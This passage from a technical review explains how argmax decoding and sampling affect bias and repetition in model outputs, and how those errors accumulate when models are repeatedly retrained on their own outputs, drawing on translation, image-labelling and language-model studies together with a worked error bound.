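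### Evidence from translation

Translation allows a direct test because researchers can compare a model's outputs with human translations of the same sentences. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. They set aside 6,000 sentence pairs from each training set and compared the human translations with pure samples and with beam search outputs.

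The samples had roughly the right length, while the beam search outputs were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz also counted single words, pairs of adjacent words, and ordered pairs of words that may have others between them. Human translations mostly agreed best with the training data on these counts, and samples often came close. Beam search outputs agreed least for nearly every count and language pair.

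They then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to see how the models spread their probability. The ranges below span the averages for the different language pairs.

| | Set-aside training data, all pairs | Test sets, German | Test sets, Sinhala and Nepali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the samples cover | 16–58% | 7–9% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output is among the samples | 54–92% | 44–49% | 5–8% |

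A translation with a probability of 1% would almost certainly turn up among 1,000 samples. Since the samples for Sinhala and Nepali covered less than 1% of the total probability on average, even the most likely translation must typically have a probability below 1%. How much a statistic changes under argmax still depends on what the other translations have in common, since thousands of them can differ in wording but have the same length.

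Sampling preserved the statistics but produced worse translations. On the German–English test set, single samples scored 26.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 39.4 for beam search.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) examined pronouns, which are close to the two-valued features in the table above. In translations from German and French into English, male pronouns are more common in the training data, and beam search made them more common still. From English into German, beam search favoured "sie", which is more frequent in the data than "er" ("he") because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she". In each case beam search overused the more frequent pronoun, as one would expect if argmax decoding is the cause.

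Roberts and colleagues' most striking figures come from a less even comparison. In German–English translation, sampling reproduced 35% of the occurrences of "she" in the human translations and 33% of those of "her", while beam search reproduced 4% and 2%. However, to give both systems the same BLEU score, they trained the one with beam search for only a third of a pass through the data. A model with so little training may be much less certain which pronoun is right, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect of beam search alone.

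Their fully trained models allow a fairer comparison on other statistics. Beam search copied source sentences into the output more often than such copies appear in the training data, while sampling at temperature 1 nearly matched the data. Sentence lengths stayed close to those of human translations under both rules. This differs from what Eikema and Aziz found, but it makes sense that length would survive argmax decoding, because the length of the source sentence largely determines it.

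Roberts and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell machine translations from human ones by their word frequencies. It identified beam search outputs with more than 60% accuracy but could not tell samples from human translations. However, when models were trained with label smoothing, their samples were the easiest of all to recognise. Label smoothing by design makes a model's distribution differ from that of the data, so these models don't meet the condition for the second premise.

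If decoding causes part of the gender error, a different search method should reduce it without retraining. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, made beam search keep candidates with different grammatical genders, then chose among them using cues from the source sentence. This strongly improved gender accuracy for three language pairs, so the models had evidently already assigned some probability to the correct forms.

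None of these experiments trained a new model on the outputs. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, did so, using a large translation model's outputs to train much smaller ones. They tested gender with sentences such as "The CEO bought a car because she is rich", where the context shows which form is correct. The accuracies for English–Swahili were as follows:

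| Model | Gender accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Large model | 52.9% |
| Small model, one beam search translation per sentence | 49.2% |
| Small model, ten beam search translations per sentence | 51.0% |
| Small model, ten nucleus samples per sentence (*p* = 0.7) | 51.7% |

Training on beam search outputs did increase the gender error, but most of the improvement came from using ten translations instead of one, and sampling added only 0.7 points. With one translation per sentence, beam search generally produced better small models, which is consistent with the lower quality of single samples. Sampling had a clearer advantage on word frequencies. Ten sampled translations of each of 100,000 sentences came closer to native Swahili text than single beam search translations of a million sentences.

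### Evidence from recent language models

In open-ended text, the input determines much less of the output, so the argmax error should be larger. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested three families of language models whose training data is public. They prompted the models with the first three to five tokens of training texts and compared the next two to four tokens the models generated with the originals. Their main measure can be read as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after accounting for the variety of the prompts.

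| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Pure sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

This is the order expected from the premises, and nucleus sampling is much closer to pure sampling than to greedy decoding. But even pure sampling gives less variety than the training data. Decoding can't be the cause, because pure sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and so passes on any errors in them. The models themselves seem to give too little variety here, whereas Cao and colleagues found too much randomness in long passages.

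Whether the nucleus cut helps or hurts depends on the task. *SOL* (2026) reports scores on MAUVE, a measure of similarity between machine and human text that runs from 0 to 1. When the model continued given openings, nucleus sampling scored 0.96, pure sampling 0.94 and greedy decoding 0.07. When it wrote texts from scratch, pure sampling scored 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.87.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment on gender to show how far a decoding rule can move outputs from the model's own probabilities. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. By default, one such model, LLaDA, draws a token for every blank but keeps only the most probable draws at each step, so less common choices are less likely to be kept. In the experiment, LLaDA wrote stories about people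 in 60 occupations.

LLaDA gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote had a female manager. If it had simply favoured the more probable gender, more of the managers would have been women. Che and colleagues attribute the shift towards men to the order in which the words are filled in. The most probable words come first, and they then make a male pronoun more likely. As with "wet again", choosing text that is probable as a whole can produce the less probable value of a single feature.

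Across all occupations, the majority gender did gain. Che and colleagues related the log-odds of a female character in the stories to the log-odds the model gave, so a slope of 1 means that the outputs follow the model. The slope was 1.80 for the default rule and 2.17 for greedy decoding. Leaving aside the general shift towards men, a slope of 2.17 would turn a probability of 0.67 into about 0.82.

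With Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, greedy decoding raised the overall share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%. If each story had a 78.6% chance of featuring a woman, and greedy decoding picked the more likely gender each time, the share would have reached 100%. Either the model was already nearly certain of the gender in most stories, or shifts towards women in some occupations and towards men in others largely cancelled out.

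## How an error in one round accumulates over many

Each model learns the errors in its training data and can add its own. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a single round of training adds an error of at most $\delta$, and people supply a fixed share of the new data in every round, the total added error never exceeds $\delta$ divided by that share. If people supply one in every five new examples, the limit is $5\delta$. The theorem applies to any decoding rule, so sampling has a lower limit than argmax decoding only when its $\delta$ is smaller, which it usually is.

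### From one round to the next

The loop starts with $n_0$ human examples. Each round adds $m$ new human examples and $k$ outputs of the latest model, so the training set of round $t$ contains $n_t = n_0 + t(m+k)$ examples.

Let $b_t$ be the distance between the average value of the statistic in the training data of round $t$ and its value in the original human data. At the start, $b_0 = 0$. The proof bounds each $b_t$ in terms of the one before:

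1. The latest model learned from data that were off by $b_{t-1}$. Consistent calibration means that its outputs differ from those data by at most $\delta$, so they are off by at most $b_{t-1} + \delta$.
2. The next training set has three parts. The $n_{t-1}$ old examples are off by $b_{t-1}$, the $m$ new human examples by 0, and the $k$ new outputs by at most $b_{t-1} + \delta$.
3. The distance for the whole set is at most the average of these three distances, weighted by the size of each part. Since $n_{t-1} + k = n_t - m$, this gives

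$$b_t \le \frac{n_{t-1}\,b_{t-1} + k\,(b_{t-1} + \delta)}{n_t} = \frac{n_t - m}{n_t}\, b_{t-1} + \frac{k}{n_t}\,\delta .$$

### Why fresh human data keep the error finite

In each round, the model's outputs can move the data away from the human value by up to $k\delta/n_t$. The new human examples move them back by $m\,b_{t-1}/n_t$, which grows with the distance already reached. The two amounts are equal when

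$$b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta .$$

The data can't get past this point. If $b_{t-1}$ is at most $k\delta/m$, the recurrence gives

$$b_t \le \left(1 - \frac{m}{n_t}\right)\frac{k}{m}\,\delta + \frac{k}{n_t}\,\delta = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta .$$

The model trained on these data can add one more $\delta$ of its own, so the amplification in its outputs is at most

$$\left(\frac{k}{m} + 1\right)\delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta .$$

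This limit requires new human examples in every round, because the original examples' share of the data shrinks towards zero.

The table shows the theorem's multiplier for $\delta$ when the loop starts with 20,000 examples and adds 5,000 per round. The first row matches Taori and Hashimoto's language experiment, which ran for 13 rounds.

| New examples per round | Round 1 | Round 13 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Limit |
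| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 human, 4,000 from the model | 1.16 | 1.96 | 2.88 | 3.65 | 5 |
| 2,500 human, 2,500 from the model | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 0 human, 5,000 from the model | 1.20 | 2.36 | 4.14 | 6.41 | none |

The factor approaches its limit very slowly because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing dataset. Few developers will retrain a model 1,000 times, so for this loop a factor of 2 is more relevant than 5.

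The bound fails at $m = 0$, where the formula divides by zero. Without new human examples, nothing moves the data back, and every round can add another $k\delta/n_t$. These additions shrink roughly as $1/t$, so their sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically. In a replacing loop without human data, each round can add a full $\delta$, and the factor is 14 at round 13.

Suppose developers instead use a replacing loop with fresh human data, discarding everything old and training each model on 1,000 new human examples and 4,000 outputs. The same reasoning gives the same limit of 5, but the factor reaches 4.8 by round 13. Keeping old data therefore delays the error without lowering its limit. It may also reduce $\delta$, since each model has more data to learn from.

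In practice, the limit depends on the share of machine-written text among new data. If that share were 24%, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages in August 2026, the limit would be about 1.3. The share among newly written pages is probably higher. The theorem also assumes a constant share, but the actual share has been rising.

### The nurse example over many rounds

Suppose the loop starts with 20,000 pictures from the nurse example, two thirds of them labelled "nurse", and adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round. Suppose also that every model learns the proportions in its data exactly.

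With argmax decoding, all 4,000 model labels in each batch of 5,000 are "nurse". The share of "nurse" labels in the training data rises from 67% to 72% after one round. By round 13, 74,000 of the 85,000 labels are "nurse", or 87%. Each batch adds about 4,667 "nurse" labels, so the share approaches 93% in the long run. With sampling, the expected share stays at 67% in every round.

The argmax labels are 100% "nurse" from the first model on, so they don't get worse with retraining. But retraining raises the probability the model gives "nurse", from 67% in the first model to 87% in the model of round 13. If the developers then switched to sampling, 87% of the new labels would still be "nurse".

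Recovery from that point would be slow, because the old data that slowed the damage also slow the repair. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses an accumulating loop in which every model learns its data perfectly and the new outputs are plain samples. The deviation from the human distribution is multiplied by $1 - m/n_t$ in each round, which is the recurrence above with $\delta = 0$. The excess of nurses at round 13 is 20 percentage points, and halving it under this recurrence would take about 540 more rounds. If the developers instead trained each model only on the latest 1,000 human labels and 4,000 samples, the excess would shrink by a fifth per round and halve in just over three rounds.

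Without fresh human data, Hardt's idealised model doesn't change at all. A sampler keeps the proportions it started with, whether or not they were right, so one that starts with 87% nurses stays at 87%.

Real samplers are less exact. Suppose each model labels pictures "nurse" at a rate 3 percentage points higher than in its training data. The errors are all in the same direction, so the recurrence holds with equality, and the share of nurses in the outputs reaches about 73% at round 13 and 82% in the limit. Sampling from a slightly wrong model can produce a large bias too, but only over many rounds and when little of the training data is human.

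### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the input distribution stays the same, which is more plausible for photographs than for prompts to a chatbot. Hardt points out that changing how often a prompt occurs doesn't alter what a perfectly trained model learns about it, as long as the prompt still occurs. But the overall statistic can still change. If people posted more cooking pictures, the share of women among all labelled people would rise even with a perfect model.

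The theorem also requires that $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto consider this reasonable when developers tune the training settings to the amount of data, as the two did in their own experiments. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues give a counterexample in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They randomly split the classes of an image dataset between two labels and inverted more of the images with one label than with the other. They then trained classifiers on between 10% and 100% of the training images and measured whether inversion was more strongly associated with the predicted labels than with the true ones.

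Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but bias amplification was low for the smallest training sets, higher for medium ones and lower again for large ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a model with very little data doesn't learn the bias, so it can't amplify it. A loop that starts with few examples could therefore make larger errors in later rounds than in the first. The proof still holds if $\delta$ is the largest error of any round, but a developer who has measured only the first model doesn't know that value.

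The result is also limited to averages over many possible runs of the loop, so a single run can drift further by chance even if the average stays in place. In one of the image experiments described below, Taori and Hashimoto reduced the imbalance between the classes, which made the first model's error very small. The measured bias then crossed the bound, and they attribute this to variation between runs.

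As a last simplification, Taori and Hashimoto draw a completely new dataset from the current mixture in each round of their proof. In a real loop, old examples stay in the dataset, along with any chance imbalance among them. Taori and Hashimoto expect the difference to be small for large datasets.

The analysis of Turgeman and Tirer supports this in the simpler case of fitting a bell curve, because their loop keeps the old draws. When generated points make up more than half of each new batch, the typical error of the fitted mean falls at the same rate as in Hardt's idealised loop. With 90% generated points, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and with 99% it takes 10<sup>15</sup> times as much. When generated points make up less than half, the error falls about as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. They also show that the curve can recover fully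 even if the share of real points shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. A share of $1/\ln t$ in round $t$ is large enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not.

### A large bound is not proof of instability

The theorem gives only an upper limit, because it adds up the errors as if every model erred by the full $\delta$ in the same direction. In the nurse example, the first argmax model is off by 33 points, so the bound for round 13 is 65 points. The actual error is still 33 points, because the share of nurses can't exceed 100%.

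The bound on the training data is also loose there, allowing an error of 32 points at round 13 when the actual error is 20. As doctors become rarer in the data, argmax has fewer left to remove, so its error relative to its own training data falls from 33 points to 13.

A small $\delta$ thus guarantees stability, but a large one doesn't determine whether retraining will be stable. Using the guarantee also requires knowing $\delta$, which Taori and Hashimoto estimate from the first model alone. That estimate can be too low, and in their language experiment, repetition under beam search exceeded the resulting bound.

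### A test with a small error: dogs

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on two image tasks, one with a small initial error and one with a large one. The first used CIFAR-5m, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A diffusion model had generated the images, and a classifier had supplied labels in place of human ones. The researchers selected images so that half showed dogs, which made dogs nine times as common as any other class. The statistic was the share of images the model labelled "dog".

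The loop began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The model labelled 80% of the new images in one version and 50% in the other. Each round trained a new network from scratch.

| | 80% labelled by the model | 50% labelled by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in the share of "dog" | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Increase in accuracy | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |

The bias grew more when the model supplied more of the labels, as the theorem suggests, but it stayed small and well below the bound. The network used argmax decoding throughout. An image usually shows clearly what it contains, so argmax has little to distort. Some image classifiers also reproduce the proportions of their training data without sampling.

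Since accuracy improved in both versions, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to stop retraining. The improvement comes from the growing dataset, which also seems to explain most of the gap between the bias and the bound. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated images, so that $\delta$ would not be expected to shrink, the bias grew more and came closer to the bound.

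The researchers repeated the experiment with a different network, with another collection of images and with ships in place of dogs, and the bias stayed small each time. In two variants, one that started with only 20,000 images and one that used an undertrained network, the bias fell when the model labelled half of the new images. The researchers suggest that each round's error decreased in these cases because the later models had more data.

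### A test with a large error: women and men

The second task used imSitu, the collection in which women's share of the cooking pictures rises from 67% in the data to 84% in a model's predictions. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported that shift and similar ones for other activities. Men's share rose from 88% to 100% for "tuning" and fell from 40% to 12% for "serving". These shifts came from a single round of training, with no feedback.

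Taori and Hashimoto started their loop with 20,000 images and added 5,000 each round. They measured the share of women in the predictions for activities in which 60% to 80% of the people are women.

| | 80% labelled by the model | 50% labelled by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 70% | 70% |
| First model | 90% | 90% |
| After 16 rounds | 97% | 95% |

With an initial error of 20 points, the bound passes 100% in the fifth round of the first version and around the thirteenth of the second, after which it no longer rules anything out. The predictions did shift nearly as far as they could, though most of the shift had already happened in the first model. The feedback added 5 to 7 of the 10 points still possible.

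For activities with mostly men, the same models moved in the opposite direction. Where women made up 20% to 40% of the people in the data, their predicted share fell below 10% within 16 rounds.

The rise from 90% to 97% needs an explanation, because the nurse example has no such rise. If a model learned the proportions for each kind of picture separately and exactly, argmax would keep choosing the label that was already most common for that kind, and the predictions would never change. In a real model, though, learning from some pictures also affects predictions for others. As more cooking pictures carry the label "woman", the model probably becomes more likely to choose that label for a new cooking picture that it would previously have labelled "man", which would explain how later models add errors of their own.

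The two image experiments didn't test sampling, so they don't show how much of the error came from argmax. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) provides an estimate for imSitu by comparing the gender skew in a model's top predictions with the skew in its probabilities. On average, the top predictions exaggerated the skew of the training data by 9.7 points, and the probabilities by 3.2. Adjusting the probabilities removed nearly all of their excess, but the top predictions still exaggerated the skew by 6.7 points.

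About two thirds of the error therefore came from having to choose a single label, and the rest came from the model. Jia and colleagues suspect that overfitting adds to the model's share by making the probabilities more extreme. If we use these averages as rough values of $\delta$ in a loop where one label in five is human, the limit is 49 points for argmax and 16 for sampling. Sampling would have made this loop much more stable, but the remaining error would still have been large enough to matter.

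### Language models without fresh human data

Two studies from 2026 examine the case in which no new human data arrive and the theorem gives no limit. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small language model on 27,752 human biographies covering 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies at temperature 0.9, and these replaced the previous training data. To test for bias, they had the model match human-written biographies to professions and compared its success for women and men.

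When the model continued the first 30 tokens of human biographies, the measured gap between women and men rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. Accuracy in this second version had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap at the end doesn't show that the model improved.

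Perplexity kept improving as bias grew, so Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show a decline. However, they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model tends to find its own text easier to predict. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 in the first version and to 25 in the second. The experiment still shows that a bias can grow with a method close to pure sampling, although it did not compare other temperatures.

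*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), by contrast, found that when language models were repeatedly trained on their own outputs, the traits under study usually stayed the same or weakened. The paper suggests that this happens because each new model imitates the previous one imperfectly and loses part of the trait. Traits grew in some runs, but the models' writing then tended to break down into repeated fragments or strings of emoji. When the training used preferences between outputs, this growth disappeared if each cycle restarted from the initial model.

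A fading trait also counts as an error under the definition of amplification, because its value moves away from its value in the first training data. But these errors don't build up as the recurrence allows. They shrink along with the trait and end when it is gone.

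## How repetition starts in a text and grows through retraining

Argmax decoding and sampling differ especially in how much they repeat text. In *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation*, Kulikov (2022) had a language model continue Wikipedia articles and counted the four-word sequences that had already occurred in the same continuation. These repeats made up 52.3% of all four-word sequences with beam search, 1.5% with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9, and 0.6% in human text. The gap arises within a single text because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Retraining can then widen the gap because a model trained on repetitive text tends to produce more of it.

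### Each repetition makes the next more probable

Holtzman and colleagues repeated the sentence "I don't know." in a model's input, and its probability rose with every copy. The same happened with nearly every phrase they tried, short or long, including randomly sampled ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it texts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times, and compared each word's probability in the later copies with its probability in the first. With "I love oranges." as the repeated sentence, for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

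After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of its words had become more probable. With further copies, the average probability kept rising until it reached a ceiling. The random strings showed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't require a meaningful sentence. But it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones greedy decoding and beam search select.

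Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling avoids most loops because sampled sentences start out less probable and because a random draw can interrupt a copy before the probabilities have risen far. In their model's texts, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats with greedy decoding and 1.4% with nucleus sampling (*p* = 0.9), compared with 1.1% in human text.

They also tested whether the rising probabilities cause the loops. They trained the model further on sentences copied many times, aiming to make each word half as probable in each copy as in the one before. Afterwards, the probability of a repeated sentence fell quickly instead of rising, and repetition under greedy decoding dropped from 44.2% to 22.0%. That is still 20 times the human level, so the effect seems to explain only part of the problem. The share of repeated sentences fell proportionally more, from 14.5% to 2.9%, which may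 be because the extra training used whole sentences.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of this copying to induction heads, parts of the network that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed that occurrence more probable. This helps in ordinary text, where names and technical terms recur. The survey also describes another kind of repetition, which appears very early in training and needs no earlier copy in the text. Here the network's attention, its weighting of earlier tokens, collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

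### How long each method stays in a loop

Suppose a text has entered a loop and the token that continues the loop has probability 0.8 at every step. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because this token is always the most probable. With pure sampling, the probability of staying in the loop for 20 more tokens is only $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01.

Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 needs more tokens to reach its threshold. If adding one token to the set supplies the missing 0.1, the loop token's probability rises to 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The chance of staying in the loop for 20 tokens is then $0.89^{20}$, or about 0.09. The table repeats the calculation for other values, again assuming that the set's total probability is exactly 0.9 whenever it contains more than the loop token.

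| Probability of the loop token | Greedy decoding: still in the loop after 20 tokens | Pure sampling | Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |

When the loop token's probability is 0.90, it reaches the threshold alone, so nucleus sampling excludes every other token and can't leave the loop either. Pure sampling still leaves the loop after ten tokens on average.

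Real loops differ from this calculation in two ways. The probabilities rise as the loop goes on, so a token that starts at 0.8 may reach 0.9 before the nucleus sampler leaves the loop. But the tokens of a repeated phrase have different probabilities, and the sampler is certain to keep repeating the phrase only if all of them reach 0.9. If one stays at 0.8, the sampler has about a 1 in 9 chance of leaving the loop each time the phrase comes round.

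Beam search can leave a loop only if a continuation outside the loop is more probable overall. When the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.9, any other token has at most 0.1, so a continuation that leaves the loop is at first at most one ninth as probable as one that stays. Its later tokens would have to make up for this, which is unlikely because tokens in ordinary text are rarely as probable as those in a loop.

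With a smaller *p*, nucleus sampling gets stuck in a loop sooner. At *p* = 0.3, the token that continues the loop excludes all others once its probability reaches 0.3. In Kulikov's experiment, 27.3% of four-word sequences were repeats at this setting, compared with 44.2% for greedy decoding and 1.5% at *p* = 0.9. Random sampling therefore protects against loops only if the set of allowed tokens is large enough.

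### Texts that never end

A loop also needs a way to stop, and some decoding rules can exclude the end token indefinitely. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a decoding rule incomplete if it leaves out some tokens at every step. Greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling are incomplete in this sense, whereas pure sampling isn't. They prove that an incomplete rule can produce an endless text even from a model whose pure samples always end:

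1. Suppose that the end token has a probability of at least $\xi$ at every step, where $\xi$ is a small positive number. The chance that pure sampling is still running after $t$ tokens is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which approaches zero. With $\xi = 0.001$, it is at most 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000.
2. The end token can nevertheless rank last at every step. A rule that always leaves out the lowest-ranked token then never selects it, and the text goes on forever.
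3. Welleck and colleagues construct a small network with both properties, so such models exist.

They then looked for the problem in trained models, counting a text as endless if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. A simple recurrent network, an older type of language model, produced no endless texts under pure sampling. It produced them for 12.35% of prompts with greedy decoding, 0.25% with beam search using four beams, and 0.06% with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.2. With the smallest version of GPT-2, 37.9% of the greedy texts reached a limit of 500 tokens.

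One remedy for endless texts is to add the end token to the nucleus at every step. This guarantees that the text ends, but it can still loop before it does. Another remedy is to build the model so that the end token becomes more probable with every step. In GPT-2, this removed all endless texts but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

In practice, developers cap the length of outputs, so an endless text enters the training data cut off at the limit. Such texts then make up a larger share of the tokens than of the texts. If 38% of the outputs had 500 tokens and the others averaged 100, the cut-off texts would supply 75% of all tokens. Taori and Hashimoto's limit of 20 tokens kept this effect out of their experiment.

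### From repetitive data to repetitive models

According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), explanations of repetition attribute it to either the training text or the trained network. The training text matters most for retraining because it is what changes from round to round.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts of five datasets by how often they repeat pairs of adjacent words. They split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, from least to most repetitive, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. With greedy decoding, the outputs were more than ten times as repetitive as the data.

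The parts could differ in more than repetition, so Li and colleagues also trained a model on a complete dataset while randomly hiding 60% of the repeated word pairs from its attention. The model had to predict later words without them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the share of repeated word pairs.

| | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
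| Greedy output, ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Greedy output, random words hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Greedy output, repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

This is strong evidence that learning from repeated words causes much of the repetition. However, removing all repetition from the training data would also remove something useful, because repeated words help the model predict human text. Hiding them raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random words raised it only to 23.5. When Li and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-2 model and hid the earlier occurrences of words related to an article's subject, the later occurrences became noticeably less probable.

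Li and colleagues go further and argue that repetition in the data underlies three rival explanations of why models repeat themselves. One is that some words are probable after many different words, and the proposed remedy is to merge these words with their neighbours into single tokens. Another is that the training objective measures how well the model predicts the next word but not the quality of the text as a whole, and the proposed remedies penalise words that have already occurred. To test their view, they applied each remedy to all of its usual targets, then only to the repeated ones, and finally to a random selection of the same size.

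| Remedy | Words affected | Repeated word pairs in greedy output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merging, all targets | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging, repeated targets only | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging, random targets | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| Penalty, all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| Penalty, repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| Penalty, random earlier words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The results for merging fit their argument, though the effect is small. The results for the penalty fit it less well, because penalising a random fifth of the words already brings most of the improvement. Kulikov similarly found that penalising a random 10% of the words in a model's outputs reduced repetition of four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 42.9% to 25.3%, while a penalty aimed at repeated sequences reduced it to 13.0%. Repetition in the data therefore looks like a major cause, but not the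 only one.

The third explanation is the self-reinforcing effect that Xu and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues regard it as a by-product of the data, since words related to the subject of a human text also become more probable after they first appear. The two accounts are compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* cites a 2026 finding that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. It also notes that the causal experiments cover few models and training methods.

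Larger models repeat less, but increasing size didn't eliminate repetition. In the OPT family of models, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still very repetitive. Further training on suitable data helped more. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model repeated 47.8% of word pairs before further training and 15.1% after training on instructions and answers with little repetition. After training on Wikipedia sentences that were in the same format but more repetitive, it repeated 54.1%. The two datasets also differ in content, so repetition in the training data may not account for the whole difference.

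### Loops that a student model adds

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones also loop when they reason step by step. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperatures, all the models looped. One with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a related one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

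*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that once repetition fills the recent part of a text, the model's attention to the latest tokens rises abnormally, which makes the loop "nearly inescapable". Loops also reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model solved 73.3% of a set of mathematics problems at temperature 0.6 but only 61.7% with greedy decoding, because greedy responses often looped or hit the length limit.

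One comparison by Pipis and colleagues resembles a single round of retraining. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was trained on the outputs of a larger teacher, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. In one case, the researchers gave the teacher the student's text up to the point where the loop began, and the teacher continued without looping, so the student's learning errors had evidently created the loop. But the student is also much smaller than the teacher, so retraining at a constant model size would probably add less repetition per round.

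Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors can favour repetition. Suppose the teacher's text, at some point in a solution, continues with the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student can't distinguish it from four other possible steps. The best the student can do is divide the 70% equally among the five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating still has a probability of 30%, so it becomes the most probable continuation.

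Greedy decoding never restates with the teacher's probabilities but always does with the student's. Pure sampling from the student restates 30% of the time, as in the teacher's text, although it often picks the wrong step when it doesn't restate. Pipis and colleagues used the same 70% and 30% split in an artificial path-finding task, and small networks trained on it looped at low temperatures.

This also suggests why argmax decoding is so prone to repetition. There is usually one way to repeat the last phrase of a text and many ways to continue without repeating it. If the word that repeats the phrase has a probability of 0.1 and 30 other words share the remaining 0.9 equally, each of those words has a probability of 0.03, so argmax decoding chooses the repetition.

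### How repetition can grow from round to round

Suppose a retraining loop starts with 20,000 human texts, and each round adds 1,000 human texts and 4,000 model outputs of the same length. Based on figures from Xu and colleagues, one round of greedy outputs would raise the share of repeated four-word sequences in the training data from 1.1% to 8.0%, while one round of nucleus samples would raise it only to 1.15%. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that more repetitive data will make the next model repeat more, though their data contained only natural repetition, not a minority of texts stuck repeating themselves.

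The theorem on calibration errors leads to a similar result. The first model's error is 0.3 percentage points with nucleus sampling and 43.1 with greedy decoding. If people write one in five of the new texts, the limit is 1.5 points for nucleus sampling, but over 100 points for greedy decoding, which makes it uninformative. The error for nucleus sampling might grow if the data became repetitive for another reason, such as earlier rounds of beam search, because more loop tokens would then reach the threshold of 0.9.

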